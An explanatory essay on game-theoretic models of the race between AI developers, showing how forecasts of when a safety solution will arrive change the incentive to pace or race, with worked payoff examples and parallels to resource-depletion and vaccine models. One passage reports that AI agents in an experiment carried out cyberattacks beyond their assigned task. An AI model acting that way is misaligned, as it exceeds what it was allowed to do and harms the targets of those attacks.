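# How Forecasts of When AI Safety Will Be Solved Affect the Race Between Developers

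## The question and the concepts it needs

Several companies are competing to build advanced AI, and a bad enough failure at any one of them would hurt everyone, including its competitors. Researchers are looking for a safety solution, meaning a method or body of knowledge that would remove most of the catastrophe risk from developing advanced AI. Nobody knows when they will find one. Economists and game theorists have built models of such races, and some of those models are relevant to how beliefs about when a solution will arrive change what the companies do before then.

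Suppose two companies, A and B, are racing to build a sufficiently capable AI system. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 100 units, but a disaster at either company leaves both with nothing. Both believe the same forecast that the safety solution will arrive in about three years. Does the forecast make A slow down or speed up this year?

One argument for slowing down is that the wait will end. Caution here means any choice that lowers present risk but requires a sacrifice, such as slower development, a pause or more testing. It would be ruinous to keep up forever but much easier to bear for three years. In a similar spirit, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes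 the essay's estimate that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The opposite answer is about as easy to defend. If a solution is three years off, the flaws in today's systems look temporary, and A may plan to take the prize now and repair the damage later. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports a related reason for optimism from the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times, survive, and learn from the mistakes. The article adds that others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, still fear there will be too little time for that. Much depends on the kind of harm, since a company can patch a model that leaks data but nobody could repair an irreversible loss of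 control.

Competition complicates both answers. In standard investment theory, waiting is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this theory to the race for human-level AI, where the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting if the winner gains a sizeable advantage. A solution also helps little if companies offset the safety it provides. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* starts from a scenario in which every developer learns how to make its systems safer at low cost, but some years later the systems on the market are as risky as before, possibly because developers traded the extra safety for extra performance.

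### A race with a shared risk

Suppose each company can either race, developing at full speed whatever the state of safety, or pace, slowing or pausing so that capability does not get ahead of safety. The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

If both companies pace, the chance of disaster is 10 percent and each company has an even chance of finishing first, so each expects 45 (half of the prize of 100, times 0.9). If A races while B paces, A finishes first four times in five and the chance of disaster rises to 25 percent, so A expects 60 and B expects 15. If both race, each again has an even chance of finishing first, but the chance of disaster is 40 percent, so each expects 30.

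So if B paces, A gains 15 by racing and B loses 30. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two forces behind this kind of temptation to race. The first is the contest itself, since speed improves a company's odds at its rival's expense. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each company bears only part of the danger its own speed adds.

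An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. In this example, both companies racing is an equilibrium, because a company that paced alone would get 15 instead of 30. Both would do better if both paced, getting 45 each, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could get 60 by racing while the other paced.

A higher risk of disaster can change the companies' incentives. Suppose the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent if one company races and 75 percent if both do. A company now expects 45 if both pace and 32 if it races alone, so joint pacing is an equilibrium. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, because each company expects 12.5 and would get only 8 by pacing alone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes such firms as wanting to stop if and only if the rival stops too. The paper opens with an exchange from January 2026,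 in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause as well. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### Putting dates into the race

None of those payoffs has a date attached, and a forecast is about dates. Three rates bring time in.

A discount rate is the percentage of its value that a payoff loses for each unit of time it is delayed. Gan assumes a rate of 0.25 percent a month, which makes 100 received in three years worth about 91 now. At 1 percent a month, it would be worth about 70. A higher rate gives a company more reason to avoid finishing late.

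The catastrophe hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. For a hazard of 1 percent a month, Gan puts the probability of catastrophe within a year at about 11 percent rather than 12, because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over three years, the same hazard gives about 30 percent. If pacing halved the hazard, the three-year figure would drop to about 16 percent. Company A has to weigh roughly that reduction in risk from three years of pacing against its lower odds of beating B.

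An arrival rate is defined the same way, but for a welcome event. Here, it is the chance per unit of time that the safety solution arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the rate is constant at one in 36 per month, or about 2.8 percent, the average wait is 36 months.

The arrival time T is the uncertain date at which the safety solution becomes available. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the solution has not arrived by time t. The name comes from medical statistics, where S(t) is a patient's chance of living past a given date. With the constant rate of one in 36 per month, S(t) is 72 percent after one year, so there is a 28 percent chance that the solution has arrived by then.

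### Three forecasts with the same mean

"In about three years" leaves a lot open. The phrase fits a known date, with the solution due exactly 36 months from now. It fits a bell-like spread centred on month 36, say with a standard deviation of six months, which puts about 95 percent of the probability within a year of the centre. And it fits a constant arrival rate of one in 36 per month. All three have a mean of three years. Their survival functions look like this:

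| Chance that the solution has not arrived by the end of | Known date | Bell-like spread | Constant arrival rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 100% | almost 100% | 72% |
| Year 2 | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| Year 3 | 0% | 50% | 37% |
| Year 4 | 0% | 2% | 26% |
| Year 5 | 0% | almost 0% | 19% |

The bell-like spread is a mean-preserving spread of the known date, which means it is more uncertain but has the same average date. The constant rate gives a forecast that is wider still, and lopsided. Half of its probability falls within the first 25 months, and a long tail of late arrivals raises the average to 36 months. A company with this forecast should allow for a solution next month, and also for the possibility that none arrives this decade.

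The forecasts also differ in what a company learns by waiting. After two years without a solution, the expected remaining wait is 12 months under the known date, about 12 months under the bell-like spread, and still 36 months under the constant rate. After three years without a solution, the known date has turned out wrong, and the expected remaining wait is about five months under the bell-like spread and still 36 months under the constant rate. With a constant rate, a pattern called exponential arrival, the time already waited gives no information about how much longer the wait will be. The arrival rate under the bell-like spread rises from below 1 percent a month at the end of year two to about 13 percent a month at the end of year three, while the constant rate stays at 2.8 percent a month.

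A bell-like spread suits a scheduled project where the work is understood and the main uncertainty is delay, while a constant rate suits a search for an idea that someone could have in any month. Safety research probably involves both kinds of work, and a forecast that gives only an average date doesn't show how much of each.

A forecast might change present caution through its mean, its shape, or both. To model this formally, we can let S(t) reduce the weight of future payoffs, much as a discount rate does. *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to model people waiting for a vaccine.

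### The early static model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, models how competition erodes safety. Later work on AI races repeatedly draws on this model, which contains no dates. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is worth zero to everybody.

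Another parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. When e = 0, a team does not care who builds a working AI, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level gains a slightly better chance of winning. The benefit is larger when the enmity (e) is higher and the spread of capabilities (µ) is smaller. But the team also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(e × n), and if that expression exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams in the same conditions, the chance is 80 percent. With two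 teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that when the two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. This information is about who is ahead, not when a safety solution will come.

The game cannot represent a future safety solution because it is static: each team chooses once, and then the race resolves. The closest it comes is a higher µ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, read µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so a discovery that made safety easier would raise it. Raising µ from 1 to 2 removes all the risk from the two-team example. But this only compares a world with the discovery to one without it. A theory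 of forecasts has to describe teams that expect the discovery in three years and hold back until then, and teams in this game cannot do that. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that one could add a dynamic process.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models developers choosing between safe and unsafe work in a race whose finish may be near or far away. That finish is the arrival of powerful AI rather than a solution to safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each advance until they decide to stop. Their companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), includes a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed while two firms decide how fast to advance. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system.

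### Uneven evidence

Most of the existing work is theoretical and can show only what follows from its assumptions. Simulations add numbers to the theory, but those numbers need a source. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development, and presents them as a scenario, not as estimates. The most important quantity for deciding whether to wait is the safety yield, which is how much protection a month of safety research adds. Gan states that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

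There are few experiments, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes direct empirical evidence on the subject as limited. In that study, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with 338 participants in the main statistical analysis. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same game. Both studies vary how risky unsafe development is, but neither includes a future safety solution, so they can't test how a forecast of one affects the players.

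The remaining source is the public record of what companies have predicted and done, but in that record several possible causes often occur together. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he gave two reasons, according to The Indian Express: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and AI agents in an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He also thought that a year or two of extra safety research would be productive, and his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributed to his call.

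## Why an uncertain arrival date works like a discount rate

Suppose a company earns one unit at the start of each year until a safety solution arrives, and the solution is equally likely to arrive at the end of year one, two or three. The company is then equally likely to earn one, two or three units in total, so its expected earnings are two units. Expected earnings can also be calculated year by year. The company is certain to collect the unit for year one, and has a two-in-three chance of collecting the unit for year two and a one-in-three chance for year three, which also adds up to two expected units.

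Counting by years weights each year by the survival function S(t) at the start of that year. These weights shrink over time, so a forecast of the arrival date can enter a model of the race where a discount rate would.

### Averaging over the arrival date

In continuous time, let u(t) be the company's payoff per year at time t while there is still no solution. Let V(t) be the value of everything from arrival onwards if the solution arrives at time t. Both are present values, so they already include ordinary discounting. If the solution arrives at T, the company gets

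∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt + V(T).

Let f be the density of T, meaning that f(T) × dT is the probability of arrival within a short interval dT around T. Weighting each scenario by its probability gives an expected payoff of

∫₀^∞ f(T) [ ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt + V(T) ] dT.

The double integral adds up the products f(T)u(t) for every pair of dates in which t comes before T, and the order of adding makes no difference. The version above fixes an arrival date and adds up the payoffs before it. Suppose we fix a payoff date t instead. Then u(t) appears once for every arrival date later than t, and the probabilities of those dates sum to S(t). The expected payoff becomes

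∫₀^∞ [ S(t)u(t) + f(t)V(t) ] dt.

The swap requires u(t) to be the same in every scenario where the solution comes after t. That is reasonable, because a company that doesn't know T in advance cannot act on it. Schnyder and colleagues take the same step in their vaccine model.

Suppose the company discounts at a rate r, so a payoff t years away is multiplied by exp(−rt). If the wait for a solution is exponentially distributed with a mean of m years, S(t) is exp(−t/m). Multiplying the two gives exp(−(r + 1/m)t), so the forecast adds 1/m to the discount rate. For a company that discounts at 5 percent a year and expects a solution in three years on average, the combined rate is about 38 percent a year. This lowers the weight of a payoff three years away from 0.86 to 0.32 if the payoff depends on there being no solution yet.

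Other forecasts add a rate that changes over time. S(t) shrinks in proportion to the current arrival rate, so the combined discount rate at time t is r plus the arrival rate at that time. A forecast with a known date therefore adds nothing to the discount rate until that date, and a bell-shaped forecast adds little until the expected date is near.

Economists had this rule long before anyone modelled AI races. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied a consumer who does not know when they will die. In Milevsky's (2011) formulation of the problem, in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, the consumer adds up discounted utility (the satisfaction from consumption) only over the dates when they are still alive, and the death rate takes the place of the arrival rate. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrate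 the rule with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the fruit first, so the bird should discount the meal at the rate at which crows tend to arrive.

### What remains after the solution arrives

Adding the full arrival rate is right only for payoffs that stop when the solution arrives. Yaari's consumer doesn't want to leave a bequest, so V is zero. But an AI company would still have its computers, staff and customers the day after a safety solution arrived.

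Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, worked out the correction for a society using up a natural resource while it waits for a substitute, such as energy from nuclear fusion. The amount to add to the discount rate is the arrival rate multiplied by the share of the resource's value that the invention would destroy. This is the full arrival rate if the invention would make the remaining stock worthless, and zero if it would leave the price unchanged. Suppose an AI company's computing capacity would keep 60 percent of its value after a safety solution. With the same 5 percent discount rate and three-year mean arrival time, the company should discount that capacity at about 18 percent a year instead of 38 percent.

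Fudenberg and Koh weight each firm's future profits by the probability that no disaster has happened yet, so the catastrophe hazard also adds to the discount rate. But a disaster in their model ends all profits, while a safety solution may start a company's most profitable period.

That difference can reverse the effect of a forecast on caution. Suppose a company faces a catastrophe hazard of 10 percent a year until the solution arrives, ignores ordinary discounting, and will receive a prize of 100 on arrival. If the arrival time is exponentially distributed with a mean of three years, the chance that the solution comes before a catastrophe is 77 percent, so the company's position is worth 77. With a mean of ten years, it is worth 50. A precaution that removes one percentage point of immediate risk is therefore worth 0.77 with the early forecast and 0.50 with the late one, because the company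 has more to lose today if it expects the solution soon.

Now suppose the same company earns 10 a year until the solution arrives and nothing afterwards, perhaps because a public solution would let cheaper rivals into its market. Its position is worth about 23 if the mean wait is three years and 50 if it is ten. The same precaution is now worth 0.23 with the early forecast and 0.50 with the late one, so the early forecast makes the company less careful.

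### Racing now or waiting for the prize

The mean of a forecast and its shape can also favor different choices. In the simplest case, one developer can finish its system now or wait until the safety solution arrives at time T. Finishing now ends in disaster with probability p and otherwise wins a prize of 1, so its expected value is 1 − p. Waiting wins the same prize at time T without risk of disaster, provided no rival has finished first.

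Let d be the discount rate plus the yearly chance that a rival finishes first. If these are 5 and 15 percent, d is 0.2. Waiting is then worth E[exp(−dT)], the average of exp(−dT) over the possible waits T, in years. Gan treats discounting and the contest separately, but here only the sum of the two rates matters.

Take three forecasts with a mean of five years. One is a known date and one is exponential arrival. Between them is an Erlang distribution with two stages, which would fit a solution that needs two discoveries in a row, each with exponential arrival and a mean of two and a half years. The values of waiting, again as an illustration, are:

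| Forecast with a mean of 5 years | Value of waiting | Developer waits if the risk from racing exceeds | Known date with the same value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known date | 0.368 | 63% | 5.0 years |
| Erlang, two stages | 0.444 | 56% | 4.1 years |
| Exponential arrival | 0.500 | 50% | 3.5 years |

If racing carries a 60 percent risk of disaster, it has an expected value of 0.4. All three forecasts have the same mean, but the developer would race if it knew the date for certain and wait under either of the other two.

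Uncertainty around the same average arrival date raises the expected value of waiting, because each further year of delay reduces that value by less than the year before. Waiting is worth 0.37 if arrival comes in year five, 0.67 if it comes in year two, and 0.20 if it comes in year eight. Arriving three years early therefore adds 0.30, while arriving three years late subtracts only 0.17. A forecast that makes years two and eight equally likely gives waiting a higher expected value than a forecast of year five for certain.

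The last column of the table applies a formula discussed by Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*. The known date that is exactly as good as an uncertain one is −(1/d) × log E[exp(−dT)], where log is the natural logarithm. Expanding the logarithm shows how much the shape can matter:

log E[exp(−dT)] = −dm + d² × variance/2 + …

The mean wait m is multiplied by d, and the variance by half of d squared, so when d times the wait is small, the mean matters much more than the variance. For d = 0.2 per year and a mean of six months, waiting is worth 0.905 with a known date and 0.909 with exponential arrival. Doubling the mean to a year lowers these values to 0.819 and 0.833, so a six-month error in the mean changes the value far more than assuming the wrong shape for the distribution.

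The opposite is true for long waits. With a mean wait of 20 years, waiting is worth 0.018 if the arrival date is known and 0.2 if arrival is exponential, because nearly all of the value in the exponential case comes from the chance of an early solution. The variance term is also a poor approximation for waits this long, since the later terms of the expansion are no longer small. Even with a mean of five years, stopping at the variance term would give a value of 0.61 under exponential arrival instead of the correct 0.5.

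### When spread makes waiting less attractive

The ranking in the table depends on how the payoff from waiting changes with T. Suppose a developer has committed to wait for as long as it takes, and each additional year does more damage than the last, because staff leave and investors lose patience. If the payoff from waiting is 1 − T²/100, the order reverses, with a known date in five years giving 0.75, the two-stage Erlang distribution 0.625, and exponential arrival 0.5.

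A payoff is convex in the arrival date T if each further year of delay does less harm than the last, and concave if each does more. Spreading out the possible arrival dates without changing their mean makes waiting more attractive if the payoff is convex and less attractive if it is concave, though in either case it may have no effect. A developer that discounts a prize at a constant rate has a convex payoff, so the standard theory predicts that it will prefer an uncertain date to a certain one with the same mean.

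Standard discounting predicts that people prefer an uncertain arrival date to a known date with the same mean. In an experiment with real incentives, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020, *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*) found that almost all subjects violated this prediction. Mu and colleagues show that such preferences can still be consistent over time. In their theory, a normally distributed arrival date is equivalent to a known date at the mean plus c × variance/2, where c can be positive or negative. The standard theory with d = 0.2 sets c at −0.2, so a forecast centred on year five with a standard deviation of two years is equivalent to a known date 4.6 years away. For a person with c = +0.2, the same forecast is equivalent to a known date 5.4 years away.

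An experiment about the timing of rewards is weak evidence about how a company's board would treat a safety forecast. But it is a reason not to assume that vague forecasts encourage waiting just because the discounting formula is convex.

### A lead that runs out

A race may also impose something close to a deadline. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and can wait that long for a safety solution without losing the prize. A solution that arrives within the 12 months is worth 1 to the developer, and a later one is worth nothing. Discounting over a single year is small enough to ignore.

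For a developer with a 12-month lead, uncertainty about a mean arrival time of nine months lowers the chance of benefiting from 100 percent, if the date is known, to 74 percent, if arrival times are exponentially distributed. With a mean of 18 months, the same uncertainty raises the chance from zero to 49 percent. Uncertainty therefore hurts the developer if the expected date falls within its lead and helps it otherwise.

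Suppose racing carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, giving it an expected value of 0.8. If the mean time until safety is solved is nine months, the developer waits when it knows the date but races when the arrival time is exponentially distributed. The results reverse if the risk is 60 percent, which lowers the expected value of racing to 0.4, and the mean is 18 months. The developer then races when it knows the date and waits under exponential arrival. Whether a more precise forecast makes the developer more cautious depends on whether the predicted date falls before or after the deadline.

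An earlier average arrival date doesn't guarantee more caution either. A developer with a two-year lead gets nothing from a solution that it knows will arrive in four years. If the arrival time is instead exponentially distributed with a mean of five years, the developer has a 33 percent chance of getting the solution before its lead runs out, even though the average date is a year later.

A new forecast favours waiting without exception only if it is earlier at every probability level. The date by which there is a 10 percent chance of a solution must be no later than before, as must the dates for every other level, and at least some of them must be earlier. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and Mu and colleagues use it to define a preference for earlier random dates. Exponential arrival with a mean of four years, for example, is earlier in this sense than exponential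 arrival with a mean of five. For any payoff that never rises with T, such a change cannot make waiting less attractive. News that brings the median forward but adds a longer tail of late dates doesn't meet this condition, and its effect depends on the developer's payoffs.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz found a similar split in their resource problem when they compared a known arrival date for the substitute with an exponentially distributed one that had the same mean. A society with a large reserve should conserve more when the date is uncertain. An early invention would make little difference, since the society would keep using the cheap resource first, but a late one could leave it short. With a small reserve, uncertainty leads to faster use of the resource, unless demand responds too weakly to high prices.

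Conserving a resource protects against an invention arriving late, while a developer that holds back an AI system during a 12-month lead is betting that one will arrive early. Much the same uncertainty about timing can therefore encourage conservation and discourage holding back. A company that builds reserves of money and staff to survive a long pause is more like the society saving fuel than the developer using up its lead.

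Dasgupta and Stiglitz also warn against replacing an uncertain date with any single date when planning ahead. A society that knew when a substitute would arrive could plan to use up its stock by then, but one that doesn't know should keep some in reserve until the substitute arrives. No known date produces the same plan. The equivalent dates of Mu and colleagues are still valid for comparing prizes, but a developer that used one to schedule a pause could run out of money or patience before safety is solved.

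### Forecasts with some chance of "never"

If a forecast gives any probability to a safety solution never arriving, its mean arrival date is infinite and therefore not useful, but waiting can still be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that no solution ever arrives, and that otherwise the arrival time is exponential with a mean of five years. With a discount rate of d = 0.2 per year, waiting for as long as it takes is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

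As time passes without a solution, the developer has to raise its estimate of the chance that one will never arrive. In this example, that chance rises from 20 percent at the start to 40 percent after five years and 65 percent after ten. The arrival rate falls from 16 percent a year to 12 and then to 7.

A developer that can change its mind has to compare the gain from waiting a little longer with the loss. If racing has a payoff of R, the gain is the arrival rate times 1 − R, because a solution would raise the payoff from R to 1. The loss from delaying the race is d × R. With R = 0.35, waiting stops being worthwhile when the arrival rate falls below about 10.8 percent a year, which happens after a little over six years. The developer then starts to race, even though the technology, the risk and its rivals haven't changed. It would have kept waiting if it had been certain that a solution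 would eventually come, with a constant arrival rate of 20 percent.

The average arrival rate can fall over time even if every expert believes the rate is constant. Suppose the safety problem is, with equal probability, either easy, with an arrival rate of 50 percent a year, or hard, with a rate of 5 percent. The average rate starts at 27.5 percent. If five years pass without a solution, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 90 percent, and the average rate falls to about 9 percent.

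*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied this kind of averaging to discount rates, using a survey of 2,160 economists. Even if each economist believed in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions made the combined rate decline significantly over time. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2009) shows more generally that the effective rate starts at the average and falls towards the lowest rate that anybody considers possible, because the higher rates quickly lose their weight in the average. The same mathematics would apply if safety researchers in a survey each gave a constant but different arrival rate. The pooled forecast would have a long tail that few of the individual forecasts had.

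The method is controversial as a way of choosing discount rates. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argues that no social preference within the standard theory of discounted expected utility supports it in general. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, considered a puzzle in which two plausible ways of averaging gave opposite answers, and concluded that the long-run rate declines towards its lowest possible value once people optimise their consumption plans. This dispute doesn't affect averaging over arrival rates, because S(t) is the probability of still having no solution, which is the average of its values under the different possible rates.

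Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied a reward that might disappear before its owner collects it. A known, constant hazard leads to exponential discounting, while uncertainty about the hazard makes the discount rate fall as the delay grows. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives Sozou's formula for one such case. When the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight on a payoff t years away is 1/(1 + kt).

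If we read the hazard as an arrival rate, 1/(1 + kt) is the probability that no safety solution has arrived by time t. The longer the search has failed, the longer the developer should expect it to continue. With k at one third per year, for example, there is an even chance of a solution within three years. After three years without one, there is an even chance of a solution within another six years, and after nine years, within another twelve.

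In Sozou's model, by contrast, someone waiting for a reward should become more patient the longer it survives, because the hazard is probably low. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that this cannot explain why people and animals often lose patience as time passes. In their model, the uncertainty is about when a payoff will come. An animal chooses a larger, later reward partly because there is some chance that it will come early. That chance shrinks as the animal waits, so it may switch to a smaller reward that is due sooner. A developer waiting for a safe prize is in a similar position, and might switch to racing even if its initial decision to wait was not a mistake.

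### Two developers who could wait together

So far, we have treated the rival only as a yearly chance of losing. Now suppose two identical developers each choose whether to race or wait. If one races while the other waits, the racer has a 40 percent chance of winning a prize of 1, and the other gets nothing whether or not the racer wins. If both wait, they share the prize when the solution arrives. Both discount future payoffs at 10 percent a year.

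Racing alone is worth 0.4 and waiting together is worth half of E[exp(−0.1T)], where T is the wait in years, so waiting together is an equilibrium if E[exp(−0.1T)] is at least 0.8. If the arrival date is known, this holds for waits of up to 2.23 years. If the arrival time is exponentially distributed, it holds for mean waits of up to 2.5 years. With a forecast of about three years, waiting together is not an equilibrium in either case.

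The difference between the two limits is only about three months, but it grows if racing alone is less tempting:

| Lone racer's chance of winning | Longest wait, known date | Longest mean wait, exponential arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 1.05 years | 1.11 years |
| 40% | 2.23 years | 2.50 years |
| 30% | 5.11 years | 6.67 years |

Both developers racing is an equilibrium no matter how soon the solution is expected. A developer that waits while its rival races gets nothing, because either the rival wins the prize or a disaster destroys it. Racing gives the developer at least some chance of winning. An early forecast can make it possible for both developers to wait, but they also need to trust each other to do so.

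The possibility that no solution will ever come can undermine that trust. Suppose the chance of this is 5 percent, and otherwise the arrival time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one year. At the start, waiting together is worth 0.43 to each company, more than the 0.40 from racing alone. After a year without a solution, the chance that none will ever come has risen to about 12.5 percent and waiting together is worth just under 0.40, so each company would rather race.

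Both companies can foresee when the agreement is due to collapse. If racing at the same time as the rival is worth less than racing alone, each would prefer to start just before then. But then the agreement would collapse earlier, and each would want to start before that as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the first day, so an agreement that looks worthwhile at the start may never begin.

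### When arrival ends the relationship

In the waiting game, an earlier solution makes restraint easier because it brings the shared prize closer. But when restraint depends on the threat of retaliation, an earlier solution may make it harder. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of future mutual racing can give firms a reason to pace now. If the arrival of a solution ends the period in which firms can punish each other, a forecast of early arrival weakens that threat.

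The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to study this. In each round, two companies choose whether to pace or race. If both pace, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a company scores more by racing, whatever its rival does.

Suppose the rounds continue until a safety solution arrives, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, so the expected number of rounds is five. Both companies pace until one of them races, and then both race in every later round. If neither races, each gets 3 a round, for an expected total of 15. A company that races at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With four later rounds expected, its expected total is 9, so neither company gains by racing first and pacing is an equilibrium.

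Later rounds are weighted here as in the integral, because the chance that a later round takes place is the survival function. This threat can sustain pacing as long as the chance of another round is at least one half, which means an average of at least two rounds. If the average is only one and a half rounds, pacing gives 4.5 and racing gives 5.5, so pacing is no longer sustainable.

Now suppose both companies know that the solution will arrive after exactly five rounds. Nobody can punish a company for racing in round five, so both race in that round. Nothing they do in round four can change that, so both race in round four too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each company ends up with 5 instead of 15, although the average number of rounds is the same as before.

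The lack of a final date makes the difference, not just the amount of uncertainty. Suppose the game is equally likely to last any number of rounds from one to nine. The average is again five and the forecast is far from precise, but both developers know that a ninth round would be the last. Both would race in that round and, by the same backward reasoning, in the first eight. The AI race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* avoids a known last round by giving each round from the fifth onwards a 20 percent chance of ending the game.

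How quickly companies can detect a breach also affects whether an agreement to pace holds. Elsewhere in their paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag, and find that a longer lag makes breaking the agreement more attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma with an average of five rounds, a company that can race for two rounds before its rival notices expects 12.2, which is less than the 15 from pacing. With an average of three rounds, it expects 9.7, which is more than the 9 from pacing. So if companies expect an earlier arrival, they need faster detection to sustain the same agreement.

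All these calculations assume that the companies get nothing from the solution, or get the same amount however they have behaved. The result changes if access to the solution depends on past behavior. In the game with a known end after five rounds, a company gains 2 by racing in the last round. If the solution is worth more than 2 to each company, and a company that has raced loses access to it, both have a reason to pace in the last round and in every round before it. A known date then no longer undermines restraint, provided the companies believe that whoever controls the solution would withhold it from a company that had raced.

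## Epidemic models of waiting for a vaccine

During an epidemic, the benefit of staying at home depends on what everyone else does. If other people are careful, few of them are infectious, and one more precaution adds little protection. Schnyder and colleagues added the discounting method to a model of this kind. They varied both the average arrival date of a vaccine and the shape of the forecast, and calculated how careful people would be while they waited.

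### The infection model

The model divides the population into people who are still susceptible to the disease, people who are infected and can pass it on, and people who have recovered or died. The susceptible share s and the infected share i change over time according to two equations:

ds/dt = −k × s × i

di/dt = k × s × i − i

The unit of time is a disease generation, the average time an infected person takes to recover. The number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible is k. Without precautions, k is 4, the disease's basic reproduction number. Social distancing lowers k.

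Infections grow whenever k × s is above 1. If people never changed their behaviour, infections would keep growing until three quarters of the population had caught the disease. After that point, which epidemiologists call herd immunity, each infected person would infect fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic would shrink.

### What each person weighs

Illness carries a penalty of 400 per generation, which averages 400 per infection. The penalty for distancing in each generation is the square of the amount by which a person lowers their own k. It is 1 for going from 4 to 3, 4 for going down to 2, and 16 for complete isolation. The average penalty for one infection therefore equals that for 25 generations of complete isolation.

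The benefit of distancing depends on how much worse off a healthy person would be if they caught the disease now. Call this loss L. It is the cost of an infection minus the costs the person would still expect to face later if they stayed healthy today. Lowering k by x reduces the risk of infection by x × i per generation, which is worth L × x × i, and costs x². The difference between the two is largest when

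x = L × i / 2.

With 1 percent of the population infected and L at 200, for example, a person would lower their k by 1.

The population in the model is so large that nobody expects their own choice to affect the epidemic. Everyone is identical, so in equilibrium the k that is best for each person is also the average k that drives the epidemic. The infected share i depends on what people did earlier, while L depends on what they will face later, so Schnyder and colleagues calculated i forwards in time and L backwards, repeating this until the results were consistent.

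The modeled epidemic starts with three infected people per hundred million. Without distancing, it would last about 10 generations of infection. If people distance but expect no vaccine, it lasts about 50, or roughly a year if recovery takes a week. People still distance less than would be best for the population as a whole, because each person ignores the infections they might pass on.

### From a vague forecast to a nearly certain one

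To vary the shape of the forecast separately from its mean, Schnyder and colleagues used a family of distributions with the density

pₙ(t) = tⁿ × exp(−t/τ) / (n! × τⁿ⁺¹).

The mean is (n + 1)τ. These are the Erlang distributions of the previous section, with n + 1 stages that each take τ on average. When n = 0, arrival is exponential. As n rises and τ falls to keep the mean the same, the forecast narrows around its mean, and at n = 40 the date is nearly certain. For a mean of 20 generations, the formula gives:

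| n | Standard deviation (generations) | Chance of a vaccine by generation 10 | Chance of no vaccine by generation 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 14 | 26% | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 3% | 6% |
| 40 | 3 | almost 0% | under 1% |

The calculations leave out ordinary discounting, so any change in behaviour comes from the forecast alone. An earlier mean led to stronger distancing for every forecast shape tested.

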